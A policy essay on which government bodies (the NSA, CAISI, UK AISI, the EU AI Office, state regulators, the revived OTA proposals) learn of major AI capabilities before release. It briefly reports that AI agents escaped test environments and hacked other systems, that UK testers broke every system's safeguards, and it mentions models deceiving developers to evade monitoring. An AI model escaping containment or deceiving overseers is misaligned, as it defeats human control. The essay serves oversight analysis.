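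Private companies build some of the tests. In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, which it developed with CAISI. It contains 600 questions about chemical processes that could serve good or bad purposes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They generally got half the answers right, and the best got about 67%. Chance alone could move a model's score by about four points either way, so small differences between models mean little. Scale also found that models usually answered a question even after flagging it as potentially dangerous, and that they were no more or less willing to answer depending on how the risk compared with the benefit.

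Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, argues that governments need their own tests because models overfit to widely distributed ones. He is right, but Scale sells tests, and Meta, whose models the government might want to examine, has owned nearly half of the company since 2025.

The methods are still unsettled. CAISI asked for public comment on a draft guide on 24 November 2026, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the help a model gives someone beyond what they already know, one of the main things a tester would want to measure before deciding that a model is dangerous. CAISI had completed dozens of evaluations before it circulated the draft.

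### The NSA's classified tests

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the NSA the leading role in judging how well AI models can hack. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process that works roughly like this:

1. Several agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides what level makes a model a "covered frontier model".
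2. A lab may ask the government whether a model still in development reaches that level.
3. If it does, the lab may give the government access for up to 30 days before any release to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The lab and the government choose those partners together.

The lab can decline at every step. The order expressly rules out using any of these steps to require a licence or a check before release. The 30 days also count back from the first release to outsiders, so a lab could use a model internally for months before the period began.

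The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the process will have gaps if major developers stay out, if the definition is too narrow or if the review is too short to find the problem. The order brought no new money. It might also make agencies a more attractive target for spies, because they collect sensitive details of frontier models.

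Outsiders cannot judge how well the tests work. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures or the starting date. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since a lab could train a model to pass them or an attacker could learn from them, but the need to keep the procedure secret is less clear.

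In August an NSA official would not tell Defense One (2026) which models the agency used or whether any lab had given it an unreleased one. "Access" could mean anything from using a company's online service to running the model on a government computer. VandeHei says the administration rejected or pulled back some models. If so, those are the most important catches by any body described here, but outsiders cannot check the claim. It is also unclear how officials stop a model under an order that forbids compulsory approval. One possibility is the Commerce Department's power over exports, which it used in the Fable 5 case.

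VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and people to test the top models for dangerous abilities, and tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters complex in Maryland. The main criticism, which Mingyan Liu makes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Churchill had the same problem with Cherwell, though the NSA has many more specialists who can disagree with one another before the director decides.

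### Who tells the president?

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so he can take the results of classified tests directly to the president. The other members named are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. All four trained as lawyers, though they can call on technical staff. The group's stated purpose is to keep America in the lead, and Trump's announcement gave it no right to inspect anything.

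The audits the companies accepted on 29 September will mostly inform the companies themselves. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that a committee of each company's board will evaluate the auditors' reports, but the published terms do not require anyone to send those reports to the government. Trump also talked about naming about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise".

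In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress told the Defense Department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must study how advanced AI might develop, including systems that match human ability across most tasks, and how the department should respond. It can consider what rivals might build as well as what American labs are building, which few other bodies do. But it has no right to enter a lab, and the first good opportunity to judge whether it has found anything out will be its report to Congress, which is not due until 31 January 2027.

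### UK AISI

The UK AI Security Institute has no statutory basis either. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It reports a budget of about £66 million a year, several times what Congress gave its American counterpart in 2024, and more than 100 technical staff. These resources let it offer labs expert testing for free, which probably explains why they send models to a government that has little leverage over them. The institute can warn ministers, the security services and the lab about what it finds, but it cannot stop a release.

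The institute worked with OpenAI from May 2025 on safeguards meant to keep ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping people make biological weapons. OpenAI gave the testers unusually deep access, including to the internal reasoning of the system that monitored conversations and to versions of the models without the normal refusals. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed some of its safeguards as a result.

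In a trends report that December, the institute wrote that its testers had found a way round the safeguards of every system they had examined. But doing so was getting harder. For two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to find a general method of extracting biological information rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. Ministers need this kind of comparison over time and cannot get it from any one lab, because each lab mostly knows its own models.

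The institute can publish such findings because it is on good terms with the labs, and it has an interest in staying that way. A lab that disliked a report could send the next model late or give the institute less access to it. There is no public evidence that this has happened, though outsiders would have trouble detecting it.

### The EU AI Office and its scientific panel

The European Commission's AI Office is the only body here with strong legal powers over AI models. It enforces the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose models, and it had more than 125 staff by its own count in 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from companies, evaluate a model through its programming interface or source code, restrict it on the European market or withdraw it, and fine the company that makes it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15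 million, whichever is higher.

The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. A developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it, so the Office can hear about a model while the lab is still training it. But the notice mainly shows that the model is large. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, labs send a fuller report at about the time they release the model, covering what it can do and how they have made it safe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

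Developers of these models must also report serious incidents. The code gives them two days to report a major disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. These are among the shortest reporting deadlines any lab has accepted. A breach like the one at Australia's Medicare portal would presumably fall under the five-day deadline if it happened in Europe.

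A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can send the Office a "qualified alert", with reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at European level or that the Office should have classed it as a systemic risk. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but does not have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company on its behalf. This gives outside scientists a formal route to someone who can act, whereas Szilard in 1945 had to look for people who knew Truman. But the panel cannot inspect a lab itself, so its members will mostly form their suspicions from released models and published papers unless the Commission agrees to ask for more.

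The first real test of these powers has come from the labs' own admissions. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, via Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as this month. The Office is following up on the companies' public disclosures and, as far as anyone has reported, did not discover the escapes itself.

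The outcome of the investigations could depend on an exemption. The Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this excludes the escapes. The exemption does not apply to testing in real-world conditions. An agent that attacks a real company's computers is operating in those conditions, but nobody intended to test it there. If the Commission loses this argument, the AI Office will have extensive powers over the models that labs sell but almost none over internal deployment, where new capabilities first appear.

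### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and is the only American law in force that makes frontier labs report on internal deployment. Its strictest rules apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months unless they propose another reasonable schedule.

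Three months is about as long as Australia waited to hear of the Medicare breach. Companies must report a "critical safety incident" sooner under the law, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow. Losing control of a model, for instance, counts only if someone is killed or injured. The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified, because its direct effects were minor. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury if this clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe.

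"Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A lab whose model made an extraordinary discovery would not have to tell California unless the lab itself thought the discovery could contribute to harm on that scale. The state would then receive a summary, but the law would give it no right to test the model. An emergency-services office also has little reason to employ people who could judge whether a summary understates the risk. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is very small for a large lab.

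The law has proved more useful, unexpectedly, as a way for outsiders to check whether companies follow their own frameworks, which they must publish and keep to. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. The group argued that under OpenAI's own framework this rating required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also act independently for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The wording was unclear, but without the law OpenAI could have changed or ignored its framework with no legal risk.

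New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law, which makes it easier for companies to comply with both. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has produced no findings yet. Companies will have to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The reports will go to a new office in the state's financial regulator, which has experience examining companies. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

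No federal law overrides these state laws. Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. Congress has had several drafts that could override them. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government stop unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

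That exchange might suit anyone who wants officials to see capabilities early, since the power to block a model is little use without the power to examine it. It is less attractive if Congress removes the state duties first and leaves the federal ones for later. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections, though a federal standard could follow.

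### The international panels

Two international bodies summarise public evidence about AI for governments, but neither can inspect a lab. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, draws on about 100 experts and has the support of some 30 countries. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI produces a yearly assessment. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026.

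Their reports are useful to most governments, which have no testing institute of their own. They also serve a minister better than one adviser's opinion, because experts from many countries have to argue over the wording. But an annual report on frontier AI is partly out of date when it appears, and the experts can only assess what labs and researchers have made public. They could not have warned anyone about the encryption findings, which the labs and American officials kept secret for months. The panels can say what kinds of surprise are likely, and how confident scientists are about the risks they already know of.

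### What staff may report

A lab's employees know about a new capability before any official does, so they could in principle fill many of these gaps. But American whistleblower laws mostly cover people who report that their employer is breaking the law, and a researcher who thinks a legal experiment is dangerous may have no protection. Until May 2024, OpenAI's departing employees also risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped that condition after journalists reported it.

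SB 53 fills part of the gap in California. It forbids retaliation against employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a reasonable belief that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Large companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Other staff, such as an engineer on another team who notices a problem, have weaker protection. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover workers nationwide and a broader range of dangers.

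The EU's general whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The AI Office opened a secure channel for such reports in November 2025. But if pre-release research falls outside the Act, there may be no breach to report.

Nobody protects a researcher who thinks a capability is important but not dangerous or illegal. People would not usually consider this researcher a whistleblower, but a government that wanted to hear early about transformative technology would want to talk to them.

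### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

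The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates frontier models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

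The public record does not show who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can have a duty to talk to an evaluator and still share more than the rules allow. OpenAI has good reason to guard its secrets, especially in a year when labs were finding weaknesses in encryption. But the company investigated its own employees, and no outside party has published an account of what they shared. The claim that colleagues are now afraid to speak is plausible, but so far it rests on the fears of three people who had just lost their jobs.

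The case also exposes a gap in SB 53: METR is a private organisation, so it is not among the recipients the law names. An employee who took the same information to California's attorney general would have a stronger claim to protection, if it concerned a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law, but METR would be much better able to understand it. Outside evaluators depend on frank conversations with the people who build and test the models. If staff conclude that such conversations can get them fired, evaluators will still receive the official documents but may not know which questions to ask. Woodruff's two blocked letters about the X-ray laser show how much a government can lose when a laboratory's management controls what its experts may tell outsiders.

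### Who would learn of a major capability before release?

Suppose a lab discovers during internal deployment that its newest model can do something very important, and the lab has no immediate plans to sell the model. The table shows what each body would learn and what would require the lab to tell that body.

| Who | What they would learn before release | The lab's duty |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Hacking ability, if the lab offers the model | None: voluntary under the June 2026 order |
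| CAISI | Mostly cyber, biological and chemical risks, if the lab offers the model | None: voluntary agreement |
| UK AISI | Whatever the lab's access allows it to test | None: voluntary agreement |
| EU AI Office | That a very large model exists, but little about what it can do | Legal: notice within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | A summary of any catastrophic risk the lab has assessed from internal use | Legal: every three months by default |
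| New York's financial regulator | Safety incidents, from January 2027 | Legal: within 72 hours of determining that one occurred |
| The lab's board and outside auditor | Whether internal controls are working | Voluntary: the accord of September 2026 |
| International AI Safety Report and UN panel | Only what is already public | None |

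## What would help governments notice the significance of AI research earlier?

The historical cases suggest that a better system than today's mostly voluntary one would need seven things. Each has some evidence behind it, but no government in those cases had all seven.

### Seven requirements

The first is *a trigger for reporting to government that does not depend on the researchers' goodwill*. Frisch and Peierls volunteered the idea of the bomb, and Berg's colleagues volunteered their doubts about recombinant DNA, but the bird flu researchers finished their experiments before any official asked whether they should. Such a trigger is hard to write, because a computing threshold only identifies large models and a list of dangerous abilities leaves out the ones nobody has thought of. The lab's own behaviour might be a better trigger. After finding the encryption weaknesses, the two companies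 restricted access to the results and tightened security around their most capable models, as Anthropic confirmed. A law could require any lab that does this to tell the government why within a few days. Some labs might then delay tightening security to avoid reporting, so the penalty would have to be large.

Officials also need *access to unreleased work*, since a lab's letters and summaries may leave out its staff's doubts. But access doesn't guarantee that officials will notice what matters. The National Academy's reviewers met Briggs's committee in 1941 and still missed the importance of the bomb, because they adopted the committee's assumption about slow neutrons.

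That is one reason to get *a second expert opinion from outside the project*. Rivals have good reason to look for faults, as Los Alamos did with Livermore's X-ray laser. Independent experts are scarcer in frontier AI, because many of the people who know how to train the largest models work for a lab or own shares in one. A government could pay one lab's staff to check another's claims, but it would have to stop them from sharing what they learned with their own lab.

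Governments have most neglected the requirement for *analysis of consequences as well as feasibility*. Forecasts of consequences have a mixed record. In 1944, Bush and Conant forecast that other countries could catch up with the United States within four years, which was nearly right, since the Soviet Union took five. Groves expected it to take much longer. A president who had read both forecasts would not have known which was right, but he would have known that the American monopoly might be short.

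People who review AI research should have direct access to the head of government, and people who want money for the research should have to go through the reviewers. Szilard's failure to reach Truman in 1945 is an argument for direct access, but Teller had such access to Reagan and used it to promote the X-ray laser.

*More than a handful of people* should know, including some whom the leader cannot dismiss. Anderson and Cherwell were well informed and persistent, but both owed their positions to Churchill, and he could ignore them without consequence. The usual objection is that secrets leak when more people know them.

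Finally, somebody needs the power to slow the research while others assess it. Temporary pauses can easily become permanent. Some tuberculosis research grants, for example, have been on hold since 2025. To prevent this, a pause could end automatically after 60 days unless a named official renewed it in writing, which would also leave a record of who extended it.

### The Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–95

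The United States once had an office that provided second opinions and analysed consequences. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes Senator Edward Bartlett, who complained in 1963 that congressional committees got their expert advice from "the very scientists who have conceived the program" and who would spend the money. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to provide early indications of the good and bad effects of new technologies.

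A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, governed the office, and its chair alternated between the two chambers. The board appointed a director, who served for up to six years and sat on the board without a vote. A separate council of outside experts advised the board. Any committee chair or the board could ask for a study, and the director could start one after consulting the board. The office could demand information from any executive agency. The board could also subpoena testimony and documents from anyone by majority vote, which required support from both parties.

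The office's early years went badly. By 1977 the first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a New York Times columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking the office over. Board members also had their own aides working inside it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) credits the recovery to reducing politicians' involvement in the work. The board stopped choosing staff and advisory panels, and John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, kept the office out of partisan fights.

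For a typical assessment, the staff put together a panel of experts and interested parties with conflicting views, hired contractors for specialised work, and wrote a report setting out options without recommending any. Staff and outside experts then reviewed the draft. After the director approved it, the board had to authorise its release. The report went first to the committee that had asked for it, and every member of Congress got a summary before the public could read it, as *The Assessment Process* describes. The office produced about 750 publications this way, including background papers and workshop proceedings. Its budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, and for much of its life Congress limited it to 143 staff.

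The office's most relevant test came in 1984, when it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on defending against missiles with beam weapons. Carter, who later became defence secretary, thought the chance of a near-perfect defence far too remote to base national policy on. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper. Gibbons had three outside experts review it, and they advised him not to withdraw it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence and that the paper revealed sensitive information.

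The American Physical Society took three more years to report on the same technologies. Congress therefore had an early, independent and largely correct opinion on Reagan's favourite project, but kept funding it. The office also lost friends over the paper. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called its work on missile defence "pernicious and distorted".

### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in 1994 promising smaller government, and cutting the office was an easy way to show that Congress would reduce its own budget too. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for it, said the office had "done a good job" but that other agencies could do the same work. Critics also called it slow, since a full study could take 18 months or more, and some Republicans thought it made liberal policies look scientific. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* points out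 that these complaints closely resembled doubts raised before the office existed.

The Federation of American Scientists blames a lack of demand, because too few members ever used the office. That is a good explanation of why hardly anyone fought to save it, but a weaker one of why Republicans chose to close it. Committee chairs controlled most requests, and Democrats had chaired every House committee from the office's founding until 1995. Ordinary House Republicans that year therefore had little reason to think the office served them.

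Packard's claim about other agencies did not hold up well. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and early 2020, fewer than one a year. It set up a larger science team in 2019. In May 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would cut GAO's budget by $200 million, to $611.9 million (Bloomberg Government, *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill*, 2026).

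### Attempts to revive it

Congress stopped funding the office in 1995 but never repealed the law that created it, so Congress could reopen it by appointing a board and paying for staff. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left it out. In May 2025, 34 representatives asked for the same amount, according to CSRL's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*. Adjusted for inflation, $6 million is less than a fifth of the office's 1995 budget.

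In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, published a draft bill, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026*, that would create a science and technology adviser to Congress with a five-year term. The adviser could demand information from federal agencies but not from companies, and either chamber could dismiss the adviser by a simple resolution. The draft also provides for monthly briefings with contributions from "leaders in technology industries", so members would hear more often from the people whose claims they need to check.

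Five House members, four Democrats and one Republican, introduced a bill on 29 October to rebuild the OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. One of them, Sean Casten, said he could judge energy technologies but could not claim the same expertise on cybersecurity (U.S. Representative Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026). Scientists and engineers on leave from universities or industry could work at the office for up to a year, and it would have to answer questions within two weeks. The bill does not specify a budget and was introduced with about two months left in the session (Will, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, 2026).

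Two weeks is long enough to summarise what experts already think, and it might create the demand that the old office lacked, but it is too short to find out what a lab has not published. For frontier AI, the old office's most valuable feature may be its board's subpoena power, which would let Congress see a lab's internal test results without waiting for a new AI law. Both parties would have to agree to use it, and a company could fight a subpoena in court until the model was no longer new.

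### Reporting, inspectors, critics and forecasts

Other proposals target the labs directly. In October 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI over safety, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst sceptical of most AI regulation, argued in Time that labs should disclose major new capabilities when they first see them in a model still under development. They agreed on this despite disagreeing about much else.

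The American government had already tried something similar. Under an order President Biden signed in 2023, companies training very large models had to report their safety tests to the Commerce Department. In 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. Cost was evidently not the obstacle. The department estimated that the reports would take about 5,000 hours of work a year across all the companies, which at $200 an hour would be $1 million, a trivial sum for this industry.

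Embedding government staff in the labs would cost more but might reveal more, because they would hear about results before anyone wrote them up. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at American power plants since the late 1970s. Four people at each of six labs, at $500,000 per person for salary, security clearance and support, would cost $12 million a year, twice what OTA's supporters have been asking for. Hiring people who could understand what they saw would be harder than funding them, because the labs could pay them several times as much.

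A standing group of critics could test both the labs' claims and the government's conclusions. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with security clearances, has advised the American government since 1960 and could do some of this work. But the Pentagon ended its main contract with the group in 2019, and JASON survived only because another agency took it on. Critics can also be wrong. In 1976 the CIA let Team B, a panel of outside hawks, challenge its estimates of Soviet strength. The panel concluded that the agency had been far too relaxed, and several of its most alarming claims turned out to be false. Critics need to put their predictions on record like everyone else, because a group whose job is to disagree will always find something to dispute.

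The cheapest proposal is forecasting with agreed warning signs. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, described a version of it in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Under his "if-then commitments", a developer commits in advance to having certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain ability. A government could similarly write down which results would make it call a meeting, order a review or ask for a pause, so that those results would be harder to explain away if they occurred.

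The forecasts themselves are less reliable. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with excellent records of predicting world events gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave an 8.6% chance. Two labs' models reached it in July 2025. This is only one question, and unlikely events sometimes happen, but a government that had waited for forecasters to become worried would have been late. Warning signs are useful partly because governments can act on them without an accurate date.

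### Capture, leaks and false alarms

Staff who work closely with a lab may start to see things its way. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its supervisors had not done more. He reported that they deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to speak up. Rotating staff helps a little, and the nuclear regulator has long limited how many years an inspector can stay at one plant. Sending inspectors' reports to someone outside their agency would also help. This kind of capture is hard to detect from outside because it looks much like cooperation. On 5 December the White House promoted the labs' joint statement on encryption alongside one from Clayton, the director of national intelligence, praising "cooperation among these companies and the federal government" (VandeHei). Promoting them may have been sensible crisis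 management, but a captured agency would have done the same.

Leaks are a more serious objection to informing a wider circle, but the atomic bomb is weaker evidence for it than people often assume. Soviet spies obtained perhaps 10,000 typed pages, and the most valuable came from people inside the project, such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Politicians need to know what a discovery means but seldom how it works, so telling a dozen more of them would add little to the risk from thousands of staff with technical access. Secrecy can also reveal that a project exists. Ord describes how Soviet scientists guessed in 1940 that America was working on a bomb when well-known physicists' names started disappearing from the journals.

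However, Ord also thinks that one of the most important secrets was that a bomb was feasible, because governments would not commit huge sums while they doubted it. A politician can leak that kind of secret in one sentence. The public warning about encryption similarly revealed to foreign codebreakers that there are weaknesses worth looking for.

Any system that reports early would produce many false alarms. Suppose labs send in 1,000 reports and ten of them matter. Reviewers who recognise 90% of the important ones and wrongly flag 5% of the rest will raise 58 or 59 alarms, of which only nine will be right. A president who heard all of them would soon stop listening. If a second, independent group with the same accuracy checks the flagged reports, about eight real alarms and two or three false ones remain, but the two groups together miss about two of the ten important reports. The gain also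 disappears if the second group mostly defers to the first, which is the same problem as counting followers as separate experts.

Even a true alarm can do damage if officials handle it badly. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings about encryption rattled markets. A single body responsible for saying how serious a finding is would have helped.

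### Secrecy and racing

A government could meet most of the seven requirements in secret and still make another closed decision. If VandeHei is right that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, a few officials are already making large decisions that outsiders cannot question. He calls the handling of the encryption findings "smart, proactive thinking", and it may have been, but readers have no way to verify that. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe's argument that secrecy can badly damage deliberation inside an organisation as well as trust between countries.

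A board like OTA's could be a partial remedy. Twelve legislators from both parties, with clearances and a few technical staff, could see the details and ask awkward questions. They would be better placed than the congressional leaders of 1944, who approved the atomic bomb's budget with advice only from the people requesting the money. The NSA could also publish how many models it examined and delayed each year, without naming them. Publishing these figures would do the agency little harm unless they were embarrassing.

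None of the seven requirements would stop officials who understand a technology from racing to build it, as Stalin did after Hiroshima. Earlier notice might even give them a head start. The best available precaution is for a government to write down its conditions for restraint, and what it would offer a rival in return, before there is a rival to beat. Truman had no such plan in 1945, though leaders under pressure may ignore one even when it exists.

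### Britain in 1941 and the encryption findings of 2026

| Requirement | Britain, August 1941 | Encryption findings, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger that does not depend on goodwill | No: the physicists volunteered | No: the labs volunteered |
| Access to unreleased work | Yes: Cherwell or his representative attended meetings | Partly: by agreement with the labs |
| Second opinion from outside | Late: Hankey's panel reported after the approval | Partly: the NSA has its own experts |
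| Analysis of consequences | No | Partly: officials planned the switch to new encryption |
| Direct route to the head of government | Yes, for one adviser | Probably, through Clayton |
| More than a handful informed | No | Partly: at least two agencies and three labs |
| Power to slow the work | Yes, but Churchill did not use it | Apparently, by request |

In Britain, a compulsory trigger would have changed nothing, because Frisch and Peierls came forward within weeks of doing their calculation. An earlier report from Hankey's panel would have given Churchill a more realistic timetable. It probably would not have corrected the cost estimate, which the American reviewers also got badly wrong. Using the power to slow the work would have been reckless while nobody knew what Germany was doing.

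An analysis of the bomb's consequences might have made more difference, though less in 1941 than hindsight suggests. In August 1941 the Soviet Union was struggling to survive the German invasion, and a paper warning of an arms race with it would have seemed absurd. The warning would no longer have seemed absurd by the summer of 1943, when Churchill was negotiating the Quebec Agreement. Anderson made the argument in March 1944, after Churchill had settled the terms of the partnership with Roosevelt.

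Informing the War Cabinet about the bomb is the change most likely to have mattered. Attlee sat in it from May 1940 to May 1945, so he would have known what the bomb was when he became prime minister that July. Ministers could also have discussed Britain's consent to the bombings before Wilson gave it on 4 July 1945. Someone would have asked what they were agreeing to, though they would very likely still have agreed.

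The American government did better in 2026, partly because the subject was cryptography. A mandatory reporting trigger would have given the labs a deadline, though it would matter far more for a lab with something embarrassing to report. A few university cryptographers with security clearances could have given a second opinion independent of the labs and the NSA, and might have explained why the official notices differed so much in tone.

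Wider consequences are harder to assess because any analysis the government did is secret. The NSA's guidance told companies how to replace their encryption. It would be useful to know whether anyone also worked out how long a pause would have to last to help hospitals and banks, and how far Chinese labs might get in that time. These questions are separate from whether the mathematics is sound, and codebreakers have no special authority on how fast Chinese labs might progress.

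The clearest gap was in Congress. The labs and the administration had been discussing the encryption work since the summer. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government stop unsafe models, and it is not publicly known whether any of them had heard about the work. If they had not, they were writing rules for unreleased models without knowing about the most important thing an unreleased model had done that year.

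The pause seems to have been a request, and at least one lab apparently agreed to it. All three companies had good reasons to cooperate with an administration that was otherwise letting them regulate themselves. A lab that was further ahead, shorter of money or less friendly with the White House might have refused, and the order that Trump signed in June does not give officials the power to require a pause.
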